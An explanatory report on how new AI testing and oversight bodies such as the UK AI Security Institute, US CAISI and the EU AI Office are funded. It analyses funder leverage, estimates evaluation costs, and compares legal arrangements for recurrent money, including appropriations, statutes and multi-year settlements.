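# Funding a new technical oversight body: securing recurrent money and avoiding dependence on one funder

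## What a technical oversight body is and how a funder gains power over it

A technical oversight body is a public, quasi-public or non-profit organisation that tests, audits or researches the safety of a technology so that others can rely on its findings. Older examples exist in drug regulation, pollution control and the tracking of software vulnerabilities. After 2023, governments and donors founded many such bodies for artificial intelligence (AI), often with start-up money but no established source of recurrent funding, which is money that arrives every year by rule or settled expectation. Many depend on one government, one donor or the companies whose products they examine. Anyone who pays for such a body, or has to judge how others pay for it, faces the risk that the money will stop and the risk that the people who supply it will gain a say in what the body finds.

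### The work and the legal forms

Testing is the most visible part of the work. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute test leading AI models before companies release them, brief policymakers in Britain and allied governments on what the models can do, and run a research programme with more than £15 million in grants. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, its duties include managing voluntary agreements with AI companies to assess their models, testing foreign models and, in theory, coordinating other federal agencies on AI risk. CAISI also works on standards, including agreed methods for measuring what a model does. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wants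 it to focus on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

An audit covers the company as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as outsiders using access to confidential material to check what a leading developer claims about safety and security, and to compare its systems and conduct with relevant standards. The auditors would look at information security, models the company uses only in-house and how its managers make safety decisions. They would publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator.

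Technical oversight bodies commonly take one of three legal forms. A public institute, such as the AI Security Institute or CAISI, is part of the state. A minister or agency head answers for it, and its money is part of a larger department's budget. A non-profit evaluator is a private organisation with no public mandate. Examples are METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own, and AVERI, the auditing research institute where Brundage works. A quasi-public body gets its founding money and mission from the government, but it is outside the civil service and runs itself.

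In October 2026, Britain announced a quasi-public laboratory that will use AI to detect and counter biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) promises it up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. The lab will not police AI companies, but a government could give a tester the same legal form. The copy of the announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* describes an independent non-profit with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers. The companies will provide computing power, model credits, access to models and technical help. So at face value, two thirds of the lab's support comes from two firms, and none of their share can pay salaries or rent.

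### The forms money takes

In the United States, an authorisation is a law that creates a body or permits spending on it up to a stated sum, but the money itself comes from an appropriation, which usually lasts a year. One paragraph of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft bill for fiscal 2027, would set the International Trade Administration's funding at $590 million. Of that, $102 million would stay available for a further year, $12 million would come from fees the agency may keep, and at least $16.4 million would have to be spent on enforcing trade duties against China. This last condition is an earmark, which restricts money to a purpose the funder names.

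Annual funding depends on the legislature passing its spending bills on time. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reports that Congress had passed none of its regular appropriations bills when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. It describes a stopgap law that keeps military construction going until 11 December, largely at the previous year's level. The same date is the deadline for averting a government shutdown, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

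The Treasury sets British departments' spending for several years ahead in a multi-year settlement, but this gives less security than the name suggests. Parliament still votes the money each year. Beyond the Vote's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology Main Estimates Memoranda 2026-27* (2026) records that DSIT, the AI Security Institute's home department, requested £917.8 million in resource spending and £15.2 billion in capital for that year. Totals can also change between settlements. For example, a DSIT estimates memorandum lists £141 million of capital that the Treasury added for the satellite company Eutelsat. The department itself may also be abolished. Computer Weekly reported that Andy Burnham's government has decided to disband DSIT, and in the House of Lords Lionel Tarassenko asked for reassurance that the institute could keep up its momentum through a reorganisation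 he expected to take twelve months.

Industry can pay in two main ways. A levy is a compulsory charge on a class of firms, set by formula, that covers a body's general running costs. A fee for service pays for one piece of work, such as reviewing one application. Fees give firms more influence, because fee income depends on what they choose to submit, whereas a firm cannot withhold a levy to show displeasure. Under auditee-pays, the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor.

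A grant is money that a government or donor gives, with terms attached, for a stated purpose and period. It ends unless somebody renews it. In *Understanding Government-Nonprofit Funding Agreements in Human Service Organizations Using Resource Dependence Theory*, Turpin and Shier (2026) observe that government agreements with non-profits often include many funder-driven requirements about how the recipient may use the money.

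In international bodies, an assessed contribution is a membership payment that a state owes under an agreed scale, while a voluntary contribution is a payment that a state or donor may give, withhold or restrict as it likes. National bodies take voluntary money too. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute also tests models from OpenAI and other companies.

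Any of these payers may give in-kind support (computing power, model access or seconded staff) instead of cash. A supplier values model credits at its own prices, so a pledge of £100 million in credits may cost it much less than that. The credits are worth to the recipient only what it would otherwise have spent on the same thing.

### Two harms that come apart

Single-funder dependence means that one funder's withdrawal would stop a body's core work. It exposes the body to failures of continuity, in which a funder withdraws and the work stops, and failures of independence, in which the work continues but its conclusions drift towards what a funder would like.

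A closure is public and has a date, but a softened finding rarely leaves a trace outside the body, since nobody else reads the earlier draft. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information about current AI assessments seldom lets an outsider work out whether someone softened or held back a bad result. A director who expects a difficult funding renewal can also drop a planned test or delay a report without any instruction from the funder, and may sincerely regard it as good scheduling.

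Measures that make an oversight body's funding more secure can make it less independent. An evaluator that is short of cash can secure its future by selling services to AI companies, but then it is evaluating its own customers. A long, unconditional guarantee from the state protects independence, but it also shelters a body that does poor work, because the state has given up the ordinary means of correcting it. Some dependence on a funder is just accountability, and the difficulty is making funding depend on the quality of the work without making it depend on the content of the findings.

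### What gives a funder leverage

In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) set out resource dependence theory, the standard account of how resources turn into influence. No organisation is self-sufficient, so each depends on outsiders for things it needs, and those outsiders gain some control over how it behaves. Pfeffer and Salancik treat the concentration and availability of resources as basic components of that control. A funder's control over an oversight body depends on three things, which are the funder's share of the body's income, the difficulty of replacing the funder, and the funder's discretion over renewal.

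For a rough comparison one can multiply them:

*L = s × (1 − r) × d*

Here *s* is the funder's share of the body's annual income, *r* is the fraction of the funder's money that the body could replace before its reserves ran out, and *d* is the fraction that the funder may lawfully withhold within the coming year. *L* is the share of income that the body puts at risk by displeasing this funder. The formula simplifies a theory that deals with far more than budgets, but it captures one feature of that theory well, which is that the funder has no leverage if any of the three factors is zero.

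Two invented institutes, Alder and Birch, each have an income of £20 million. Alder receives £18 million (90%) from a government under a statute that fixes the payment for ten years and gives the minister no power to withhold it. Birch receives £6 million (30%) from a foundation that decides every March whether to renew, and the rest from a levy. In the same autumn, Alder prepares a report that will embarrass the government, and Birch prepares one that will embarrass the foundation.

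Alder could never replace £18 million, so *r* is zero. But *d* is also zero, because the minister could punish the institute only by changing the statute, which takes a bill, a majority and a public argument about motives. The product is therefore 0.9 × 1 × 0 = 0. The foundation can punish Birch by doing nothing, so *d* is 1. If Birch could find half of the £6 million elsewhere in time, the product is 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15, or £3 million of its income. Birch's director will probably think about the March decision while editing the report, because £3 million in salaries depends on it.

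The comparison between Birch and Alder can reverse. Birch might have three other foundations ready to fund it, in which case *r* approaches one and its current foundation has little leverage. Alder's statute will expire, and in its final year *d* rises from zero to one and the government's leverage rises to 0.9, six times what Birch's foundation had. A ten-year guarantee therefore postpones the funder's power, and a body that wants to stay independent needs the next funding decision well before the old term ends.

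A body also needs resources other than money. Newcastle University's *Resource Dependence Theory* lists information, materials and legitimacy alongside funding. For AI testers, the scarce resource is often access to unreleased models, which developers control. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant this access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. A tester funded entirely by taxes can therefore still depend heavily on the companies it tests.

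A government can also influence an institute it houses without changing its funding. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, Transformer reports. CAISI's appropriation that year was $10 million, the same as in the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. No calculation of income shares would have predicted the restriction on publishing.

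### How the current AI bodies compare

The three quantities are a reason to ask how much money any oversight body has, who pays it, what law backs the payment and how long the funding lasts. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year and received a government grant of £240 million in 2025. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces £120 million more. "Not checked" below marks a detail that may well be public.

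| Body | Latest annual budget | Payer | Legal basis | Length of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66m, before the £120m announced in October 2026 | UK government; companies add to its research grants | Part of DSIT, which the government has decided to disband | Period not stated for either the £240m or the £120m |
| US CAISI | About $15m: $10m appropriation and half of a $10m loan | US government | Office within NIST; duties not in statute | One fiscal year for the appropriation, two years for the loan |
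| EU AI Office | Not checked | EU budget | Part of the European Commission; duties under the EU AI Act | Not checked |
| Canadian institute | Not checked | National government | Not checked | Not checked |
| Japanese institute | Not checked | National government | Not checked | Not checked |
| Korean institute | Not checked | National government | Not checked | Not checked |
| Singaporean institute | Not checked | National government | Not checked | Not checked |
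| METR | Not checked | Donors | Private non-profit | Not checked |
| AVERI | Not checked | Donors | Private non-profit | Not checked |

The figure for CAISI's funding depends on whether one counts its loan from a federal fund for modernising government technology. Mint leaves out the loan and compares the British institute's £66 million with $10 million for CAISI. Transformer includes this year's half of the loan and puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Even with the loan, CAISI accounts for a very small part of the budget of its parent, NIST. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the draft bill, proposes $1.1 billion for NIST and has no separate figure for CAISI.

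Comparisons between countries are even less reliable, because governments often announce totals without saying what period they cover. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI* (2024), which argued for a larger American budget, ranked announced US funding below that of Britain, the EU, Canada and Singapore. The paper had no stated duration for the EU's initial budget, so it assumed five years to calculate an annual figure. Japan had not yet announced a sum, and Korea was still planning its institute.

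The British £120 million also has no stated time period. It would add £40 million a year, or about 60%, to the institute's budget if spread over three years, and £12 million a year, or 18%, if spread over ten.

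## Working out what the mandate costs each year

Whether an extra £12 million or £40 million a year is generous depends on the duties the institute must carry out with the money. To turn a mandate into an annual cost, a funder lists those duties, counts the evaluations they require, and prices the staff, computing, premises, legal work and administration.

### From duties to a number of evaluations

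Only some duties grow with the number of models. NIST's job notice *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* describes one team at CAISI, which the government has since renamed CAISSI (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). The team evaluates American and foreign systems, builds test software, tracks AI progress and briefs officials. Doubling the number of models would roughly double the evaluation work but leave the amount of briefing about the same.

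A single total doesn't show this difference. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, a memo by Robusto for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged Congress to grant NIST's request for an extra $47.7 million for AI work. The memo lists five duties the money would fund, from evaluating the most advanced models to developing standards, but doesn't give the cost of any of them. A legislator who wanted to cut $10 million could not have told from the memo which work would stop.

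The number of evaluations also depends on how often models change after their release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want reviews after major changes as well as periodic deep assessments. The AI Security Institute (AISI) counts new tools such as web search, extra training for a specialist field and outside research advances among the changes that can affect what a model can do. If an institute tests *M* models a year and retests each one *u* times on average, the number of evaluations is

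*E = M × (1 + u)*

With 12 models, half of them retested once, *u* is 0.5 and *E* is 18.

### Staff and the pay gap

In December 2025, NIST advertised evaluation jobs at CAISI for $120,579 to $195,200 a year. It could hardly have offered more, because the 2026 pay table from OPM, the federal personnel office, caps salaries in San Francisco at $197,200. OpenAI's stock awards alone average $1.5 million per employee across about 4,000 staff, more than seven times the federal cap (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). The average is a poor guide to what a tester would earn there, because it covers every kind of job and a few very large awards could raise it. Even so, no public institute is likely to match it.

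Michael Kratsios told a House hearing in July 2026 that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reports. He wants CAISI to recruit them for "tours of duty", or limited periods of public service, and said this takes resources. CAISI's hiring terms already fit the idea. NIST hires under a special authority for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, and it may extend an appointment up to four years without a new competition.

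Short tours also cost money. An institute with 36 technical staff who each stay two years has to replace 18 a year. If each newcomer needs three months to pass security checks and learn the tools, the institute loses 4.5 person-years annually, worth about $1.1 million in salaries, benefits and payroll taxes at the rates in the budget below. Four-year tours would halve the loss. Testers on short tours may also expect their next job to come from a company whose models the institute is testing.

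### The cost of running the tests

The computing cost of one evaluation is the number of tasks times the number of attempts per task times the cost per attempt. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes, which developers charge by). The total becomes large because a reliable result needs many tasks and repeated attempts.

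*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running nine models once through nine sets of tests cost about $40,000 for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps). Running the tests eight times would cost about $320,000. Repeating them matters because an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on one attempt may succeed on all eight only 25% of the time.

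Testing models on longer tasks costs far more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. A tester who saves money by stopping attempts early will make models look less capable, and therefore safer, than they are. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

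Artificial Analysis (2026) lists the price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. OpenAI charges 90% less for input the model has already processed and 25% more for input it stores for reuse. Agents repeatedly reread their own history, so most of their input qualifies for the discount. If an attempt uses a billion tokens, of which 94% are reread input, 5% are newly stored input and 1% are output, it costs $940 + $625 + $500, or about $2,000.

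Some tests also need expensive material. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cyber test would require him to buy information about zero-days, which are unpublished software flaws (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Each one can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

Sampling can reduce the cost of testing. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) reports that running a fifth of the tasks in a popular software-repair test cost between $41 and $80, depending on how expensive the selected tasks were, compared with about $225 for the whole set. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) tests successive halving, which tries many agents briefly and then concentrates spending on the most promising. On the same test, this method needed only 6.6% of the full spending to meet the paper's target for choosing an agent. A safety tester could use it to find the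 set-up that gets the most out of a model, but would still have to pay for the long attempts that show what the model can do at its best.

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* also finds that estimates of the full cost can be too low when they are based on tasks chosen for their difficulty. An institute that runs a pilot to set its budget should therefore pick the pilot's tasks at random.

### A budget for sixty people

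The budget below is for an invented American institute with 36 technical staff and 24 others. Half of the technical staff run evaluations, at one person-year each, and the other half build tests and do research. Each evaluation has two parts:

- **Standard tasks:** 300 tasks × 8 attempts × $25 = $60,000. The $25 is 2.5 times AISI's average, because GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as the model before it.
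- **Long tasks:** 20 tasks × 5 attempts × $2,000 = $200,000.

The 100 long attempts cost more than three times as much as the 2,400 standard ones. Everything in the table without a named source is an assumption, including all quantities.

| Line | Calculation | Source of unit cost | 12 models ($m) | 24 models ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical salaries | 36 staff (54 for 24 models) × $175,000 | Within the range NIST advertised | 6.30 | 9.45 |
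| Other salaries | 24 staff × $130,000 | Assumption | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Benefits and payroll taxes | 35% of salaries | Assumption | 3.30 | 4.40 |
| Model usage | $260,000 per evaluation | Based on AISI and Artificial Analysis | 4.68 | 9.36 |
| Rented chips for research | 64 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.50 | Hourly price in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Zero-days for cyber tests | 10 × $75,000 | Middle of the range in Axios | 0.75 | 0.75 |
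| Outside specialists | $50,000 per evaluation | Assumption | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Secure facilities | Lump sum | Assumption | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Legal work and insurance | Lump sum | Assumption | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Overhead | $40,000 per member of staff | Assumption | 2.40 | 3.12 |
| **Total** | | | **25.65** | **36.20** |

Even without reserves, the total for 12 models exceeds both CAISI's $10 million appropriation and the $20 million in a pending bill. But it is only about a quarter of the $100 million that the bill's sponsor thinks CAISI needs. Staff account for half of the total, even at federal salaries.

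The AI Security Institute (AISI) provides a rough check on the invented institute's budget. AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, so it spends at most £660,000 per technical staff member, or about $880,000 at $1.33 to the pound. The invented institute spends about $710,000. AISI's figure should be higher because it also funds outside research.

Overhead is easy to forget when a larger agency provides the building. Robusto notes that in fiscal 2024 Congress funded the new AI institute while cutting NIST's overall budget by more than 10%. In a letter to Senate appropriators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and other groups complained that many NIST facilities were in disrepair and researchers had to rely on makeshift solutions.

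### Twice as many models

Doubling the number of models from 12 to 24 raises the number of evaluations from 18 to 36. Spending on model usage and outside specialists also doubles. Technical salaries rise by half, because only half of the technical staff run evaluations, and benefits and overhead rise with the number of staff. The other budget lines stay the same, although 18 more staff might eventually need another secure room.

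The total cost rises by 41%, and the average cost of an evaluation falls from $1.43 million to $1.01 million. Each additional evaluation costs about $590,000. A legislature needs this figure when it widens a mandate, because the old average would overstate the cost of the new evaluations.

If a funder paid for the extra computing and specialists but not the extra staff, the total would be only $31.2 million, but each evaluation would get half as much staff time. Testers are already short of time before a release, and some told Axios that they now have days instead of weeks.

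### Projecting the cost over three to five years

Salaries and rent are fairly predictable, but spending on model usage is not. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on the same tests rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because the leading models were larger and did much more reasoning before they answered. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also stresses how fast the cost of a given capability falls. This decline benefits people who use AI, but a safety institute has to test the newest models and so faces the rising cost.

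The evidence for the rise is thin. Gundlach and colleagues had only five to seven record-setting models for each test. On one of their three tests, the average running cost across all models stayed roughly constant. They also left out many of the newer agent tests, which are especially expensive.

AISI's findings allow a separate estimate. AISI estimates that the length of cyber task that leading models can complete has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown by a factor of 5.9 a year. The number of tokens needed grows roughly as the task length raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, which implies that each year the hardest tasks a model can complete will need about 3.5 to 5.9 times as many tokens as the year before. The cost will grow just as fast unless tokens become cheaper.

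Suppose the invented institute's model usage triples each year while everything else rises by 3%. Its budget grows from $25.7 million in the first year to $64.4 million in the third. If model usage stays flat instead, the third-year budget is $26.9 million. If it keeps tripling, model usage alone would cost $379 million in the fifth year. No funder is likely to pay that, so the institute would have to run fewer attempts or drop the long tasks. It makes more sense to fund staff and premises for several years and reset the computing budget annually, based on the measured cost of recent evaluations.

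Britain has planned a flat budget for AISI. DSIT (2025) set its funding at £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (£240 million in total). The department describes the money as enough to maintain current operations. With inflation at 3%, the last £60 million would buy what £55 million buys in 2026/27, so some of the £120 million announced in October 2026 may go towards rising costs.

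### Counting support in kind

Developers can lower an institute's cash budget by giving it free model access, computing credits or secondees (staff on loan who stay on the developer's payroll). Suppose they waive all $4.68 million of the invented institute's model charges, supply credits for half of its rented chips ($0.70 million) and lend it three engineers in place of three hires ($0.71 million). The cash budget falls to $19.6 million. The mandate still costs $25.7 million, and the developers cover 24% of that even though they provide none of the institute's cash income.

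The way to make this support visible is to price it at replacement cost, which is what the institute would have to pay for an adequate substitute:

- **Model access:** the tokens the institute actually used, at list price. Evaluators often share a single connection with strict usage limits, according to Axios, so the amount a developer offers may be more than a tester can use before the release.
- **Computing:** the hours used, at the market rental price. The same applies to support from governments. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing on top of its budget, according to the AI Security Institute, but it shares those machines with other users.
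- **Secondees:** the salary and benefits of the person the institute would otherwise have hired. The developer's own pay would inflate the figure.

Unreleased models have no replacement cost, because only their developers can supply them. Twelve of the invented institute's 18 evaluations take place before release, and the model access for them is worth $3.12 million at list price, or 12% of the full budget. If the developers refused access, two thirds of the evaluations would stop. The institute should therefore publish, for each developer, both the value of its support and the share of evaluations it could stop.

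Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, evaluators have to "stay on their good side." Paying the full list price would not change that, since a developer can refuse to sell access to a model it has not released. The institute would need a legal right to test it.

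## Writing recurrent money into law

An institute with a legal right to test models still needs money every year to run the tests. Ministers and legislators can commit that money in five main ways, which differ in who can stop it and how much notice the institute gets.

### Five ways to commit money

| Arrangement | What it protects against | Who can still stop the money |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial decision: a minister finds money in a department's budget | Delay at the start, since no bill is needed | The minister or a successor, at any time |
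| Annual appropriation | A minister who would rather spend the money on something else that year | The legislature, by voting no or by not voting in time |
| Statute with authorised sums | A minister who wants to abolish the body or change its duties | The legislature, every year, as before |
| Multi-year settlement | Yearly bargaining, and the short job contracts that come with it | The finance ministry, by reopening its plan |
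| Money outside the annual vote: a permanent law directs a payment every year | Deadlock, and legislators who want to punish a finding through the budget | A majority willing to change the law, and anyone with discretion over the payment |

The table lists the arrangements roughly from weakest to strongest. A statute with authorised sums secures a body's existence but not its income, so it is stronger than an annual appropriation only if the money is also appropriated. Under the first three arrangements, *d* in the leverage formula (the share a funder may lawfully withhold within a year) stays at or near 1. A multi-year settlement usually lowers *d* in practice, because a finance ministry that breaks a published plan has to explain why. Only the last arrangement can reduce *d* to zero in law.

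Congress can also strengthen an annual appropriation by allowing more than a year to spend it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would give the Commerce Department's telecommunications office until 30 September 2028 to spend its $50 million, and would set no deadline for the Economic Development Administration to spend $357.8 million on its assistance programmes. A body with that kind of money can save some of it for a year in which Congress is late to pass appropriations.

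### Why an authorisation pays for nothing

The US Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. An authorisation alone therefore provides no money, and Congress can appropriate far less than it authorised. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $17.8 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2026. The spending bill that negotiators agreed for that year contained $8.8 billion, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*.

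Congress also funds things it has not authorised. House rules discourage this, but members can waive them. The Congressional Budget Office found that appropriations for 2024 included more than $500 billion for activities whose authorisations had expired. CAISI has received money for three fiscal years without a statute of its own.

An authorisation does not guarantee a body funding, and in practice a body can operate without one. It is still useful, because duties in a statute bind future ministers as well as the current one, and a stated sum gives the body's supporters a figure to ask for. Transformer argues that a statute would help insulate CAISI from political influence and that the added stability might attract more talent.

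### CAISI's money and legal status

The Commerce Department set up the American institute in November 2023, after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Congress passed no law to create it. When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the department chose to keep the institute under a new name. The department's discretion also let officials remove the institute's director and stop its publications in 2026.

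CAISI's appropriation has stayed at $10 million since fiscal 2024, so at 3% inflation, the fiscal 2026 money bought what $9.4 million would have bought in fiscal 2024. CAISI was also not guaranteed the full amount. Federal Budget IQ quotes the joint explanatory statement for fiscal 2026, in which congressional negotiators explained how agencies should use the money. It directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million to CAISI's work. "Up to" sets no minimum, so NIST could have given CAISI $4 million and still complied.

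Explanatory statements have the force of a statute only if the spending act gives them that force. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that committee explanations do not legally bind an agency that receives a lump sum. Agencies usually follow them anyway, because the same committees write next year's bill.

CAISI's $10 million loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund. How much CAISI must repay depends on its agreement with the fund, but the general rules favour repayment. From February 2024, the General Services Administration, which runs the fund, required agencies to repay at least half of any new investment. Since May 2025 it has prioritised full repayment, although it may accept less for urgent cybersecurity and modernisation projects, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*.

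If CAISI had to repay the whole loan over five years, it would lose $2 million a year, a fifth of its present appropriation. Its later budgets would then have paid for its early hiring. CAISI can't count on a second loan, because both chambers' proposals for fiscal 2027 contain $5 million in new money for the entire fund, half of what CAISI alone borrowed.

A pending House bill, H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The bill text (House Science Committee, 2026) would require the Secretary of Commerce to establish the centre within 60 days of enactment, so a later secretary could not lawfully abolish it on their own authority. The committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026.

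The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year and then withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte said nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure, but not one that would endanger the bill's progress.

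Transformer reports that a House procedural rule bars a bill from allocating more to an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million for CAISI. Two sources told Transformer that the rule stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them, but Roll Call reports that Obernolte offered his in committee. Either way, the amount stayed at $20 million.

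That figure could limit CAISI's funding for years. With 3% inflation, the $20 million for fiscal 2032 would buy what $17.3 million buys in fiscal 2027. Congress can appropriate more than it has authorised, but opponents of an increase could then cite the figure in the statute as the agreed amount. Drafters can avoid this by tying the sum to inflation or by authorising "such sums as may be necessary", a standard phrase that sets no figure.

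H.R. 9363 will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it lapses, its supporters would have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Obernolte's partnership with Democrats on AI may not last until then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan is reworking another AI bill she wrote with him and may advance it without him.

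### Living on stopgap money

The Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft of the bill that funds NIST on 12 November 2026, six weeks after the fiscal year began. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* opens with general support for AI research at NIST, but any sum for CAISI has no effect until Congress passes the bill. The committee had not announced a date to consider the draft, according to Smith (2026) in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*. By 30 November, the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate had passed none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*.

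Until then, CAISI is funded by the stopgap law that Trump signed on 2 September, which runs to 11 December. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) considers another stopgap the most likely outcome, again at existing funding levels. The White House has reportedly suggested 31 March as the new law's end date, and some Democrats prefer February.

At last year's rate of $10 million, CAISI has about $2 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December. If the delay lasted until 31 March, it would have had $5 million for 182 days. If Congress then voted the full $20 million, CAISI would have $15 million left for the remaining 183 days and would have to spend three times as fast. It could not triple its staff in April, so it would have to carry money into the next year, if the law allowed that, or buy whatever it could buy quickly. Stopgap laws also normally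 forbid agencies to start new activities, so a new kind of test planned for October would have to wait until spring.

A lapse in funding is worse, because most federal employees may not work during one, even as volunteers, unless someone's safety or property depends on it. A 43-day shutdown came before the previous year's stopgap, according to the *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026) by COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science. An institute that runs 18 evaluations a year at an even pace would miss about two in 43 days, and the companies would be free to release their models in the meantime.

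### How Britain and the EU commit the money

Britain's AI Security Institute has more secure funding than CAISI but no firmer legal status. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million in start-up money, and no statute establishes it. Its four-year spending plan provides a flat £60 million a year until 2029/30. H.R. 9363 would establish CAISI in statute but would not provide any money.

The main risk to the British plan comes from ministers and the Treasury, who can change it without asking Parliament to repeal anything. In 2025 the Treasury said it would hold its next spending review in 2027, long before the institute's current plan runs out. Parliament poses little threat. The House of Commons has not voted down a department's spending request in about a century. Each year Parliament also grants departments an advance, usually around 45% of the previous year's money, to cover the months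 before it approves the full amount in the summer.

British law offers a way to protect an institute from its own department. The 2022 act that created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, prevents ministers from dissolving the agency by regulation for ten years, but it doesn't fix how much they must pay it. A similar clause would at least have settled the AI Security Institute's survival before the government decided to disband its parent department, DSIT.

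The EU AI Office has firmer duties than either institute. The European Commission established it by decision in January 2024, and the EU AI Act then made the Commission responsible for supervising companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which it does through the Office. Only the European Parliament and the member states' governments, acting on a Commission proposal, can remove this duty. But the Office is part of the Commission and has no legal personality, so the Commission decides how many people to assign to it. It began with about €46.5 million from existing EU programmes and a plan for more than 140 staff.

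The Office's permanent posts depend on the Commission's administrative budget, while much of its technical work depends on the Digital Europe Programme, which funds computing, AI and other digital projects. Both come under the EU's seven-year budget, which ends in December 2027. For 2028 to 2034, the Commission has proposed merging Digital Europe into a much larger European Competitiveness Fund, where supervision would compete for money with support for industry. Every member state's government must agree to the new budget, and the European Parliament must consent.

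EU law handles a late budget better than American law does. If governments miss the deadline for the seven-year budget, the treaties extend the final year's spending ceilings. If the annual budget is late, the Commission can generally spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's amount each month. Staff would therefore keep their salaries. But the Digital Europe Programme's legal basis also ends in 2027, and the Office could not sign new contracts under the programme until legislators had passed a replacement.

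### Two agencies with statutes

The Office of Technology Assessment advised the US Congress on science and technology from the 1970s. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 gave it a governing board with equal numbers from each party and, after its first two years, authorised whatever sums were necessary. By 1995 it cost about $22 million a year. The Republicans who had just won both chambers wanted to cut Congress's own spending, and they ended the office's funding in the annual spending bill for fiscal 1996. Supporters in both parties tried to save it by amendment but failed, and the office closed in September 1995.

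Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so the office still has a legal basis and an unlimited authorisation, but it has had no staff for three decades. In 2019 House appropriators proposed $6 million to reopen it, but the final spending law left the money out. An annual appropriation favours those who want to end a body, because its supporters must win a majority every year and a single defeat can close it.

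The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, has the protection that the Office of Technology Assessment lacked. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, must transfer to the bureau the amount its director considers reasonably necessary. The act originally capped this amount at 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. It also exempts the transfers from review by the appropriations committees.

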